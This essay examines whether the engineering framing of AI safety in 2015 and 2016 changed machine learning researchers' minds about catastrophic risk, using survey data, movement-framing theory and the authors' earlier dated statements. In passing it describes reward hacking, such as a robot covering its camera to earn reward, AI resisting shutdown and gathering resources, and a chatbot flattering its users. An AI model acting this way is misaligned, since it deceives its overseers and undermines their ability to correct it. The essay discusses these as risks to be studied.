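# Telling converts from the already concerned among machine learning safety researchers

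## How AI safety was presented to machine learning researchers

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, especially unintended harm. Most of it concerns machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples or earn a high score, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out in full.

People come to the field for different reasons. Some have the ordinary engineering goal of making learning systems work as intended. Others worry about catastrophic risk, the chance that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. (Existential risk covers only the last two.) A person can have both motives, and they lead to many of the same research problems.

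In 2015 and 2016 a small number of researchers presented AI safety to the machine learning community as the engineering problem of preventing accidents and unintended behaviour in machine learning systems. This engineering framing makes no claim about catastrophe. Researchers took up the problems, and many people who work on AI safety have since said that advanced AI could be catastrophic. This does not show that the framing persuaded them, because several of the people who wrote the founding documents were already worried about catastrophe, and the same may be true of many who followed.

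### Why talk of catastrophe sounded speculative

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, and what might happen if someone gave such a machine a badly chosen goal. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) retells his best-known example. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips works out that it could make more by turning the Earth, including its inhabitants, into a paperclip factory, and that it should stop anyone from interfering. By the end of January 2015, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had all voiced worry about superintelligent machines.

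Most machine learning researchers understandably heard this as speculation. Neural networks had recently become good at recognising images and playing Atari games, but each system did only what it had been trained to do. For Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), a journalist asked several prominent researchers about superintelligence, including Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. The article is scornful, though the journalist chose them for their research records, not their published opinions. None of them expected superintelligence to arrive unannounced. Vicarious, an AI start-up in which Musk had invested, was doing nothing about that possibility. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has landed there,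 and Scientific American repeated the comparison. In the September 2016 *Overview* from AI100, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of experts wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) is a better guide to what the profession thinks than remarks to journalists. It reports a survey of authors from the two main machine learning conferences of 2015. The survey ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016, and 352 people replied, 21% of those contacted. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The survey also included an extract from an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, for why highly advanced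 AI might be dangerous. Thirty percent of respondents thought it pointed to no real problem or an unimportant one, 31% thought the problem was moderately important, and 39% thought it was important or among the most important in the field.

Yet 63% thought that working on the problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. That combination suggests that the common objection was about timing. A fair number of researchers would accept that the argument had some merit, but few could see what practical work they could do on it. By mid-2016, then, some degree of concern was already fairly widespread among machine learning researchers, most of whom had no connection with AI safety.

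### The 2015 open letter and its research priorities

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is an open letter of a few paragraphs from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that supports research on making AI robust and beneficial. It describes the steady progress of AI, mentions the end of disease and poverty as benefits one might hope for, and calls for research on how to gain the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", which it does not specify. It comes closest to stating the problem when it says "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which hardly anyone could disagree with.

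CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, reported over 70 signatories to the letter on 11 January 2015, and the total later passed 8,000. The signatories include leading AI scientists and people whose main work was catastrophic risk, such as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They also include LeCun, Bengio and both founders of Vicarious, whom Popular Science found unalarmed that same month. Four members of the Stanford panel that dismissed superhuman robots had also signed. A signature on this letter is therefore very weak evidence that the signer feared a catastrophe.

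The letter referred readers to a longer document with the same title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which *AI Magazine* printed later in 2015. It divides the work into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term priorities are practical and cover unemployment, legal liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, and four technical matters: verification (did I build the system right?), validity (did I build the right system?), security against attackers, and control by human operators once the system is running. The paper illustrates validity with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, when the instruction should have been about how clean the floor is. If the robot can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

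The long-term half of the paper considered systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and argued that such systems might escape control. A system that selects actions to complete a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot complete the task once it is off. For similar reasons it would tend to gather resources. The paper also discussed an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine improves itself rapidly and repeatedly, but quoted an earlier panel of AI researchers that had reported "overall skepticism" about the idea. It argued that these outcomes need only a non-negligible probability, not a high one, to justify a modest investment in research, just as people insure their houses without expecting them to burn down.

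The 2015 material is therefore only partly an example of the engineering framing. The letter itself mentioned only engineering and good intentions, but the attached document included, about halfway through, a sober argument that people could lose control of AI. It appeared under the name of a researcher who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. If someone who read both later became worried, that explicit argument might be the reason.

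### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

A much purer example appeared in June 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, were six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They took as their subject accidents, by which they meant harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that arises because people designed a system badly, and they sorted the ways of having one into five research problems:

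- Avoiding negative side effects: the system damages things that its objective fails to mention.
- Avoiding reward hacking: the system finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score.
- Scalable oversight: checking the system against the true standard costs too much to do often.
- Safe exploration: the system has to try new actions in order to learn, and some of them do lasting damage.
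- Robustness to distributional shift: the system meets conditions unlike those of its training, and carries on with full confidence in wrong answers.

The paper uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example throughout. Its example of reward hacking uses reinforcement learning, the type of machine learning in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn it a numerical reward. Suppose the designer rewards the robot for achieving an environment free of messes, and the robot judges this through its own camera. The robot can earn the reward by cleaning the floor, but it can also earn it with less effort by switching off the camera or covering the spill with something opaque. If the robot learns to do this, its training procedure has still worked as such procedures do, by finding behaviour that scores well, and the fault is that the score differs from what the designer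 wanted.

The cleaning robot example doesn't require a clever robot, let alone a superintelligent one, and a student could build a toy version. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reports no experiments of its own, but it proposes some of roughly that size for each problem. For distributional shift, it suggests training a speech recogniser that can tell when it is uncertain, then testing it on noisy and accented speech. Proposing experiments like these answered the complaint about timing. But the paperclip machine has the same defect as the cleaning robot, because both pursue a literal objective past the point where anyone wants them to. A researcher who spent a year on the small version might have come to find the large one credible through that work, or might have chosen the work because they already found it credible.

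Amodei and colleagues acknowledged the connection to concerns about superintelligence but did not rely on it, so a reader could agree with the whole paper while thinking the paperclip story absurd. They noted that public discussion of accidents had mostly focused on superintelligent agents with the wrong objective. In their opinion, "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and doing so could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". A later section briefly described the "Futurist Community", including Bostrom's institute at Oxford and Yudkowsky's in Berkeley, and presented their own empirical approach alongside it as useful against "potential risks, both short- and long-term". Their conclusion treats small accidents as a very concrete threat and the risk of larger ones as "more difficult to gauge", though worth preparing for.

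The two announcements that went out with the paper kept to the same line. For Google, Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, wrote that most earlier discussion of AI safety had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and described the five problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". A day earlier, in OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Paul Christiano and Greg Brockman had presented safety as a matter of "preventing accidents" and acknowledged that many machine learning researchers wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet. They hoped the problems would "inspire more people to work on AI safety research". That is a hope about what people would work on. It implies nothing about what those people would come to believe. (The word "catastrophic" does occur in OpenAI's announcement. It refers to actions such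 as a robot's falling off a ledge.)

### From taking up the problems to changing one's mind

Researchers took up these problems, and Burden et al. describe several sets of standard tests later built around them. AI Safety Gridworlds covers safe exploration, side effects and reward hacking (which it calls reward gaming) in simple simulated worlds. In OpenAI's Safety Gym, a simulated agent has to navigate around hazards. SafeLife measures side effects.

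Attitudes to catastrophe also shifted. In July 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the three pioneers known as the "godfathers of A.I.", saw the technology as a potential source of humanity's downfall. Given the earlier *Popular Science* interview, Bengio looks like a clear case of a changed mind. It is hard to say what changed it, because AI progressed rapidly in the intervening eight years, which included the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

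The inference to be tested is that the engineering framing persuaded researchers to worry about catastrophic risk, because many who took up the problems under that framing later voiced such concern. For this test, an entrant is a researcher who starts work described as AI safety, whatever the motive. Prior concern is serious worry about catastrophic risk held before entering. Conversion is a person's change from no serious worry to serious worry after encountering the engineering framing.

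Two hypothetical entrants both published on reward hacking in 2018 and signed a warning about extinction in 2023. The first read Bostrom in 2014, became frightened, and chose reward hacking because it was the respectable topic closest to that fear. The second liked puzzles about reinforcement learning and became worried around 2021. Their publication lists and signatures are identical, but only the second can be a convert. If most entrants resemble the first, the field could fill with worried people even if the framing changed nobody's mind.

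This is more than a theoretical possibility, because some of the founders plainly resemble the first entrant. Many others might too, given where early recruits came from. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most beneficial uses of money and careers, was an early source of people and funds for work on catastrophic AI risk. Its members were often worried about that risk before they worked on it. Toby Ord, who founded Giving What We Can, one of the movement's first organisations, signed the 2015 letter, and Amodei and colleagues thanked Ord among others for helpful discussions.

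Funders have the most direct use for knowing whether the engineering framing produces converts or mainly gives already worried people a respectable occupation. If it produces converts, paying for technical workshops and benchmarks changes what researchers believe as well as what they do. Otherwise, the money funds research that may be well worth having but persuades very few people. The answer also matters to people who design recruitment and training programmes, because they must decide whether to open with reward hacking or with extinction. The audience is large enough for that choice to matter. According to *AI in 2025*, the research organisation FAR.AI drew over 300 people to an alignment workshop in San Diego in December 2025.

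Critics of the field want to know whether it is so alarmed now because technical experts looked at the evidence and changed their minds, or because a group that was alarmed from the start attracted like-minded people. The distinction also matters to historians, who have to decide what caused what. Burden et al. describe speculation maturing into an academic discipline, and they credit the influx of talent and money after 2014 to Bostrom's book and the success of deep learning. On that account, the worry could have come from the book, and the engineering problems would have given worried people something to publish.

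## What would count as the framing changing someone's mind

Conversion is a change in a person's private beliefs, but outsiders can directly observe only what a researcher says in public and works on. Beliefs, public statements and research topics often change together, but any of them can change without the others. A doctoral student may take up safe exploration because a supervisor has a grant for it, and think no more about catastrophe than before. Another researcher may become frightened in 2019 and tell no one for four years while continuing to work on improving image recognition.

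Statements can also change when beliefs don't. A worried researcher who expects colleagues to laugh has a good reason to keep quiet. Many researchers may be in that position, each assuming that the others are unworried, which social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. If a few respected people then speak up, many others can follow within months, and it will look as if the whole profession had changed its mind.

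The observer also has to decide how much worry counts as serious. Based on the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, an observer who asks researchers how likely a disaster is may count more of them as worried than one who asks what is worth working on. Either standard will do if the observer uses the same one before and after the framing. If the earlier evidence is an interview about superintelligent robots and the later evidence is a signature under one sentence about extinction, a researcher can seem to have become seriously worried without having changed their mind.

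### Four kinds of entrant

Suppose that 100 people enter AI safety under the engineering framing, and that five years later 60 of them are seriously worried about catastrophic risk. An all-knowing observer might sort them like this (the numbers are invented):

| Kind of entrant | On entering | Five years later | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly concerned before | Worried, and a dated record shows it | Worried | 30 |
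| Silently concerned before | Worried, with no record of it | Worried | 15 |
| Converted after | Not worried | Worried | 15 |
| Never concerned | Not worried | Not worried | 40 |

An ordinary observer has to rely on dated traces, which are reliably dated records of what someone believed, or whom they associated with, at the time. A blog comment from 2012, a donation receipt or an old email would count. "Silently" in the table means that the person left no such trace, even if they often talked about their concern in private.

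To this observer, the 15 silently concerned entrants look exactly like the 15 converts. Both groups have a blank record on entering and voice worry later. The observer therefore counts 30 converts, twice the true number. The 40 who never became concerned are a reminder that entry by itself is no evidence of belief, since they did the same research without sharing the fear. (The table has no row for people who arrive worried and later stop, though presumably there are some.)

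### Reaching sympathisers and transforming views

Sociologists who study how movements recruit ran into this distinction decades ago. Snow, Rochford and colleagues (1986), in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, drew on fieldwork with two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements. They argued that people take part in a movement only if their own way of understanding an issue fits the movement's way, and they called the process of achieving that fit frame alignment. They described four forms of it. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, later reviewed the research and defined each form, and each has a plausible counterpart in AI safety:

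- Frame bridging connects a movement with people who already agree with it but have no link to it. A silently worried researcher reads "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and discovers a respectable way to work on the worry.
- Frame amplification strengthens a value or belief that people already hold. Engineers like systems to do what their designers intended, and the cleaning robot that covers up the mess appeals to that preference.
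- Frame extension adds the concerns of possible supporters to the movement's own. The research priorities of 2015 put unemployment and the legal liability of self-driving cars in the same document as loss of control.
- Frame transformation replaces an old understanding with a new one. A researcher who thought the paperclip machine absurd comes to regard it as a fair warning.

Of the four kinds of frame alignment that Snow and colleagues describe, only transformation amounts to conversion. Bridging would bring in people who were already concerned but had not said so, and amplification and extension could bring in people who never become concerned. So even if Snow and colleagues are right that nobody participates without some frame alignment, a researcher could enter the field after agreeing only that learning systems misbehave and that somebody should fix them.

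Benford and Snow suspected that bridging was among the most common of the four, and noted that few studies dealt explicitly with transformation. Their main exception was a study of a Black feminist collective that tried to overturn myths about rape directly, partly by countering them with FBI statistics and social science research. The engineering framing did not directly challenge anyone's view of catastrophe. If it transformed anyone's view, it probably did so indirectly, through the experience of working on the problems or through the people one met while doing so.

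The framing's popularity isn't much evidence that it changed minds either. According to Benford and Snow, a framing tends to mobilise people better when it matches their everyday experience. The idea of reward hacking matches the experience of anyone who has trained a program by reinforcement learning and watched it find some stupid way of scoring points. But a framing that matches what people already know and value requires little change in their views, so it can spread widely without converting many people. Benford and Snow also complained that studies of contests between framings tended to be tautological, because they identified the winners as those whose framing resonated most. It would be a similar mistake to argue that the engineering framing must have persuaded people because the field grew.

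Benford and Snow's review separates getting people to agree from getting them to act, or "moving people from the balcony to the barricades". The engineering framing was meant to get researchers to act, by working on five problems, even if they disagreed about catastrophe. Benford and Snow also class all four forms of alignment as strategic, because movements use them deliberately to recruit members or gain resources. But a framing's effect can differ from what its users intended. It might fail to convert the people they hoped to convert, or convert some they had wanted only as research colleagues.

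### The framing effect

Even a genuine convert might have become worried without the engineering framing. The framing effect is the number of converts who would not have. Finding it means comparing each person's later view with the view they would have held at the same date if nobody had presented AI safety as engineering, but AI had improved at the same speed and *Superintelligence* had still been published. Suppose 10 of the 15 converts would still have become worried on seeing how capable AI systems had become. The framing effect is then 5, and the observer who counted 30 converts has overstated it sixfold.

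Nobody can observe the same person both with and without exposure to a framing. Researchers can estimate the difference for groups, most convincingly by randomly assigning people to different framings. But someone who tells an interviewer "I would never have come round otherwise" is guessing what they would have thought if they hadn't encountered the framing.

Whether the framing counts as having changed someone's mind depends on the date of the comparison. Suppose someone entered in 2018, became worried in 2019 because of work on reward hacking, and would otherwise have become worried in early 2023 after using ChatGPT. The comparison shows a framing effect for this person in 2020 but none in late 2023. Yet the framing brought the change forward by about four years, which could matter a lot to a funder who wanted worried researchers early.

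How much credit the engineering framing deserves also depends on what the founders would have done otherwise. If they would have said nothing, we should compare the framing with silence. But if they would have talked about extinction at machine learning conferences, that might have persuaded some of the five, and the framing would deserve less credit. Others might have walked out, along with people who in reality took up the field and were converted later.

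The framing effect also leaves out researchers whom the framing kept from becoming concerned. A researcher who might have been alarmed by reading about superintelligence could have read about the cleaning robot first and concluded that the whole subject was ordinary debugging. If this happened to 3 of the 40 who never became concerned, the framing converted 5 people, but the group had only 2 more concerned members than it would have had without the framing.

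### Rival causes of a changed view

At least four other causes could make entrants worried or make them seem worried. These have to be ruled out, and how much each contributed among AI researchers is an open question.

The most obvious other cause is progress in AI. In 2015 a sceptic could point out that a program that played Atari games could do nothing else. By 2023 that reply was much weaker, both for people who had worked on the five engineering problems for years and for people who had never heard of them. Progress and the framing might also work together. Someone who has spent a year on reward hacking may see a chatbot flatter its users and recognise the same defect in a far more capable system, while a colleague sees a useful product with an irritating habit. If neither the year's work nor the chatbot alone would have changed the researcher's mind, this person counts towards the framing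 effect, even though progress was also necessary. The shares of credit assigned to each cause therefore can't be expected to add up to 100%.

Colleagues are another possible cause. People who talk about extinction over lunch supply arguments that the engineering papers leave out, and a newcomer may be persuaded or may simply want to fit in. Funding probably affects research topics first, because people with a grant to study robustness will study robustness. It could also affect what they say, since applicants learn what a funder likes to read, and perhaps what they believe, if they come to think that whatever they are paid to do must be important.

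Greater freedom to speak, by contrast, changes only what researchers say. It makes those who were already concerned but kept quiet look like converts. The engineering framing may have contributed to that freedom by making safety a respectable subject. That would be a real and quite possibly valuable effect of the framing, but it would not have changed what those people believed.

### The indirect route through colleagues

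The framing may also change someone's mind indirectly, through colleagues. For example, it might make safe exploration attractive to a researcher with no interest in catastrophe, who takes a job in the area. The researcher then works every day with people who worry about extinction, and after a couple of years worries about it too.

Something like this happens in at least one other movement. In a book about American activists who oppose abortion, the sociologist Ziad Munson found that many joined before they had strong beliefs about the issue, according to Lehigh University's *From a social outing to pro-life mobilization*. Shields, in *The Accidental Activists*, a review of the book, reports that Munson collected 82 life histories of activists and classed only 13% as "self starters". According to Commons Library's *Movement lesson how do we build movements that welcome people*, 23% of the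 activists supported abortion rights when they attended their first event, and another 20% were undecided.

Munson's work shows that taking part can come before believing, but we can't use these percentages to work out how often it leads to believing, because they cover only people who became activists. They leave out, for example, a visitor who came to one event, remained in favour of abortion rights and never returned. Entering a research field is also a much larger commitment than going to an event with a friend, so existing beliefs may well play a bigger part in it.

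The indirect route counts under the definition of the framing effect, because without the framing the researcher would not have taken the job, met those colleagues or changed their view. A funder who wants to know what a technical workshop achieves should count it for the same reason. But a critic who asks whether technical experts examined the problems and found them alarming is asking a narrower question. If four of the five people in the framing effect changed their minds through colleagues, the funder would count all five as converts, while the critic would count only the one whom the problems convinced, even though the colleagues may have had excellent arguments. The sensible course is to count both routes and report them separately.

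The indirect route also makes it harder to separate converts neatly from the already concerned. In the invented group, the 45 people who arrived worried are the most likely source of the lunchtime arguments, so a field that began by attracting worried people may convert some of the others as a result.

### Why selection and influence are hard to separate

Estimating the influence of colleagues is difficult because people choose their colleagues. Selection occurs when people who already hold a view choose a field or are chosen for it. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the difficulty with a question parents ask, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might jump after Joey because Joey's example inspired him. Or they might both be thrill-seekers, the sort of people who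 jump off bridges, and have become friends through a shared love of roller coasters. Or they might both have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was collapsing and jumping was safer than staying.

All three explanations also apply to a laboratory where a senior researcher was worried in 2017 and a newcomer became worried in 2019. The senior researcher may have persuaded the newcomer. A taste for long speculative arguments may have drawn both to the same laboratory and made each likely to worry eventually. Or both may have become worried by watching AI improve.

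Shalizi and Thomas proved that observational data cannot in general separate the first two explanations when the shared trait is unobserved. The senior researcher's worry is a clue to that person's tastes and, because people with similar tastes tend to work together, to the newcomer's tastes as well. The newcomer's tastes affect whether the newcomer worries later, so the senior researcher's worry in 2017 predicts the newcomer's worry in 2019 even if the two never discussed the subject.

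Taking account of the newcomer's own earlier view does not remove the problem. A historian would hope to find a reliable record that the newcomer was unworried in 2017, and such a record would help to establish that a conversion took place. But it would not show whether the laboratory caused the conversion, because the same tastes might have made the newcomer worried by 2019 in any laboratory.

The third explanation also has difficulties. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) points out that people with social ties also tend to share surroundings, which can affect all of them at once. Researchers at a leading AI company, for example, may see a demonstration of a powerful system months before the public does. If they all become worried soon afterward, they may have influenced one another, or the demonstration may have worried each of them separately.

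Shalizi and Thomas also ran a simulation that bears on the idea that engineering problems make people worry. They set up a network of two clusters, each containing one type of person, and gave everyone a choice of colour that type did not influence. The simulated people repeatedly copied their neighbours, with a little random noise. After a few hundred steps colour had become clearly associated with type, and during a single run the association even reversed direction. Similarly, researchers on reward hacking could be far more worried than researchers on speech recognition even if studying reward hacking doesn't alarm people. A few early worriers might have happened to work on reward hacking, and their opinion might have spread among the people they worked with.

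An observer can identify influence by measuring either all the traits that affect later belief or all the traits that affect who works with whom, but this information is rarely available. If a laboratory admitted people purely on their exam marks, for instance, an observer who had the marks could make a fair comparison. Measuring many traits in the hope of including the right ones is less reliable. One study of how an online service spread among instant messaging users matched people on 46 characteristics, but Shalizi and Thomas thought that unobserved traits could still account for some of the apparent influence. They suggest that it may be more realistic to look for bounds, the largest and smallest effects that the observations allow.

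### Correcting the count for missing and misleading traces

Counting converts is easier than explaining them, and here an observer can do some arithmetic. Let P be the number of people who arrived concerned, C the number of true converts, and s the share of prior concern that left a dated trace. If the observer treats every worried person without a trace as a convert, then:

apparent converts = C + (1 − s)P

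In the invented group, P is 45, C is 15 and s is two thirds. A third of the 45 left no trace, and the observer mistook these 15 for converts. Adding the 15 true converts gives the observer's total of 30. The error does not depend on C, so the observer would still have counted 15 converts if the group had none.

Traces can mislead in the other direction too. A student may have gone to an effective altruism meeting in 2014 for the free pizza, and an observer who finds the attendance list will record a prior concern that never existed. Let f be the share of people without prior concern whom the traces wrongly mark as concerned, N the number of people whose records the observer examines, and O the number in whom the observer finds a trace. Then O is made up of sP true cases and f(N − P) false alarms, and rearranging gives:

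P = (O − fN) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how many people have a disease when the test for it is imperfect. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains how the correction works and when it fails. It fails completely if s equals f, because a trace that is equally common among the concerned and the unconcerned can't distinguish them. A signature on the 2015 open letter may be almost as uninformative, because people signed it for such different reasons.

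Suppose the observer examines the 60 people who are worried after five years and finds traces for 30. With s at two thirds and no false alarms, P is 45, which leaves 15 converts. If f rises to 0.05, P falls to about 43.8 and converts rise to about 16.2. False alarms matter more if the observer searches the records of all 100 entrants and still finds 30 traces, because those records include more people who never had the concern. P then falls to about 40.5, which leaves about 19.5 converts if everyone who arrived concerned is still concerned.

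The result is far more sensitive to s. Suppose again that there are 60 worried people and no false alarms. If three quarters of prior concern left a trace, P is 40 and there are 20 converts. If 60% did, P is 50 and there are 10. If only half did, all 60 arrived concerned and nobody converted. A value below half is impossible because P would exceed the number of people in the group. Edwards and colleagues advise discarding values that conflict with the observations like this. An observer who knows nothing about s can therefore conclude only that the number of converts is between 0 and 30.

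To narrow that range, the observer needs to find people whose earlier views are known from another source, such as private diaries, and check how many of them also left the ordinary sort of trace. But people who volunteer their diaries may be more open than most, in which case the observer will set s too high and find too many converts.

The group also needs to be large. Edwards and colleagues work through a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In an earlier study that compared the survey's test with a more reliable laboratory test, the survey's test detected 94.1% of real infections and gave a false alarm for 1 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Private opinions have no laboratory standard to check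 against, so finding even 32 machine learning researchers whose views in 2014 are known for certain would be a good result.

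## What the first authors had said before they published

The claim that founders of the field already feared a catastrophe needs testing on a group that nobody picked to suit the answer. The six authors of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" will do: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. The list is short and fixed, and these six wrote the purest early example of the engineering framing. Their paper came out in June 2016, so what matters is the dated traces that each of them left before that month. Each author gets one of three codes:

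- A: the author explicitly stated, before June 2016, that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and that this deserved serious attention.
- B: the author made no such statement on record, but had a dated association with people or organisations devoted to catastrophic AI risk.
- C: no dated trace has turned up.

A strict count includes only the As, and a loose count adds the Bs. An A requires the author's own words, since other people's summaries tend to sharpen or soften a view. The paper itself and the announcements released with it don't count.

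The cut-off is the date of publication, which for a founder can be years after they entered AI safety work. An A therefore doesn't quite establish prior concern as defined earlier, but it does show that the author already took the danger seriously when presenting the subject to other researchers without relying on that danger.

### The October 2013 meeting

On 27 October 2013 five people met to argue about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, spoke for the institute. The visitors were Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell; Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. MIRI (2014) published an edited 62-page transcript and, in its summary, described the three visitors as "members of the effective altruism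 community".

That is enough to give Amodei and Steinhardt a B. But they had come largely to disagree with Yudkowsky, and Karnofsky opened by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy. A coder who had only the guest list might suppose that they shared Yudkowsky's fears.

Yudkowsky's main worry was that an AI could behave well through thousands of trials and then turn disastrous once it became much more capable. In his example, programmers want an AI to make people happy, and at first it can do so only by making them smile. Later it becomes able to produce smiling faces directly, and covers the world with them. Steinhardt thought this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI", and Amodei objected that it had a very brittle model of the world. Yudkowsky replied that its model was fine, since it could tell happiness from a smiley face, and that the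 programmers had misunderstood its goal. According to MIRI's summary, Amodei and Steinhardt found this whole class of failures implausible.

Amodei suspected that the faults that would make an AI dangerous would usually also stop it from working. He thought that perhaps "a large fraction of the potentially world-ending AIs" would get basic facts about the world wrong first, and so never threaten anyone. Yudkowsky answered that an AI has to work to be safe, but can work without being safe. Amodei also doubted that an AI with opaque components, such as a neural network for vision, "would necessarily be dangerous", and he expected designers to find ways to make an AI less likely to manipulate its users.

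Yet he conceded several points. He agreed that an error in the part of an AI that rewrites its own code could twist its purposes. He accepted that a paperclip maximiser was possible in principle. He even accepted that most possible AIs are, in some mathematical sense, paperclip maximisers, and thought the whole field would agree if someone put it that way. He also thought an AI seemed dangerous if its plans took account of how people would react to it. None of this amounts to saying that AI might well cause a catastrophe. Someone who enjoyed the argument but wasn't worried could have said all of it, and so could someone who was quite worried but thought MIRI had the wrong picture of how AI would develop.

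Steinhardt conceded more. He agreed that making a superintelligence safe would take far more work than making a Mars rover safe. He thought working out how an AI should acquire its values was "a pretty real problem", though he expected people to have strong incentives to solve it before AI surpassed them. He wanted MIRI to study how an AI with unlimited computing power could learn what someone else wants, and he was already arguing with people who didn't see why that mattered. Towards the end he said everyone in the room roughly agreed about how hard the problem was and disagreed about "various sociological things". But a problem can be hard and worth solving without threatening humanity, so Steinhardt also stays at B on the transcript alone.

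A stronger quotation from the conversation could easily misrepresent the speaker. MIRI paraphrased parts of the conversation and edited it partly for privacy. Steinhardt had a disclaimer inserted at one point, saying that several of his remarks were attempts to understand Yudkowsky's position and did not reflect his own beliefs. Steinhardt also drafted the summary, Yudkowsky rewrote his own side of it, and the participants dropped a couple of points because they couldn't agree on the wording.

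Versions of three of the paper's five engineering problems came up at this meeting. Yudkowsky warned that 10,000 trials in simulation and one in the real world do not come from the same distribution, a problem called distributional shift. The smiling faces are an example of reward hacking. Amodei, interpreting a suggestion of Karnofsky's, described an AI that explains its plans and asks people whether the steps make sense, which is close to scalable oversight. Two of the paper's authors had therefore discussed much of its subject more than two and a half years before it appeared, in an argument about the end of the world. They may not have got these problems from Yudkowsky, since machine learning researchers had been publishing on changes of distribution for years.

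The participants also discussed how to interest academics. Amodei thought it would be enough to explain in English what the problem was and why people should care about it, because researchers were clever enough to do the rest. Yudkowsky expected that MIRI would have to solve at least half of a problem before it could hand the rest to anyone else. The 2016 paper fits Amodei's approach fairly well, although it gave accidents as the reason to care.

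### Steinhardt's essay of June 2015

Steinhardt made the clearest statement of any of the six in an essay called *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. It came twenty months after the meeting, and he lists it on his Stanford web page with the date June 2015. He wrote it mainly for other researchers and divided it into "ordinary engineering" and "extraordinary engineering".

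His ordinary engineering complaint was that machine learning models are opaque, hard to take apart and fragile. One program for identifying names in text was 92% accurate on the data it had been built for but 58% accurate on data that looked very similar. He thought building an AI deserved at least as much thought as building a bridge. A reader could agree with all of this without considering catastrophe.

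Then he asked whether AI needs precautions beyond those of normal engineering. "My tentative answer is yes", he wrote, and listed five dangers: cyber-attacks, autonomous weapons, AI that pursues too narrow a goal, sudden mass unemployment, and systems too opaque to understand or correct. He concluded that highly capable AI poses "several concrete global catastrophic risks".

That phrase alone would not be enough for an A. Steinhardt defined a global catastrophic risk as one that could affect a large fraction of the world's population "in a material way", which a bad enough recession would do. But he also described a risk that is catastrophic by any definition, the permanent loss of human control. He expected AI to outperform people eventually in essentially every domain, and thought it "doubtful that humanity will continue to have direct causal influence over its future" unless someone took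 specific measures to ensure it.

Steinhardt considered each danger "individually unlikely but not implausible", thought AI would probably do more good than harm, and did not expect it to surpass people soon. Still, he focused on damage on a global scale because he thought only that would justify substantial precautions, and he recommended research that could begin at once. Steinhardt gets an A because he expressed serious concern explicitly in a dated source.

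The essay also suggests that Steinhardt's view had changed since the transcript. In 2013 he asked Yudkowsky why values should be so different from beliefs. Yudkowsky answered that reality "bites back" against a false belief, because predictions fail, but nothing similar happens to an AI with the wrong values. In 2015 Steinhardt called this asymmetry "fundamental" and explained it in much the same way. He also granted that a powerful AI pursuing too narrow a goal "may seem implausible at face value", but argued that it was possible, at least in theory.

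It is hard to tell how far Steinhardt's view moved, because he was already making a version of the point about values later in the 2013 meeting. But if he did change his mind, he did so a year before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, and after discussing superintelligence with people who feared it. Karnofsky, Muehlhauser, Christiano and Nate Soares, who had co-written MIRI's research agenda, were among those who commented on a draft of his essay. If most people in the field were like Steinhardt, the old argument about superintelligence would have done more to persuade them than the engineering framing did.

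### What Open Philanthropy recorded

In August 2015 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published the results of a first investigation into risks from advanced AI. It named Amodei, by then a research scientist at Baidu, and Steinhardt as two of its scientific advisors, and reported "many informal conversations" with them about the future of AI. Its staff also interviewed Steinhardt formally for the investigation that month (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015*, 2015).

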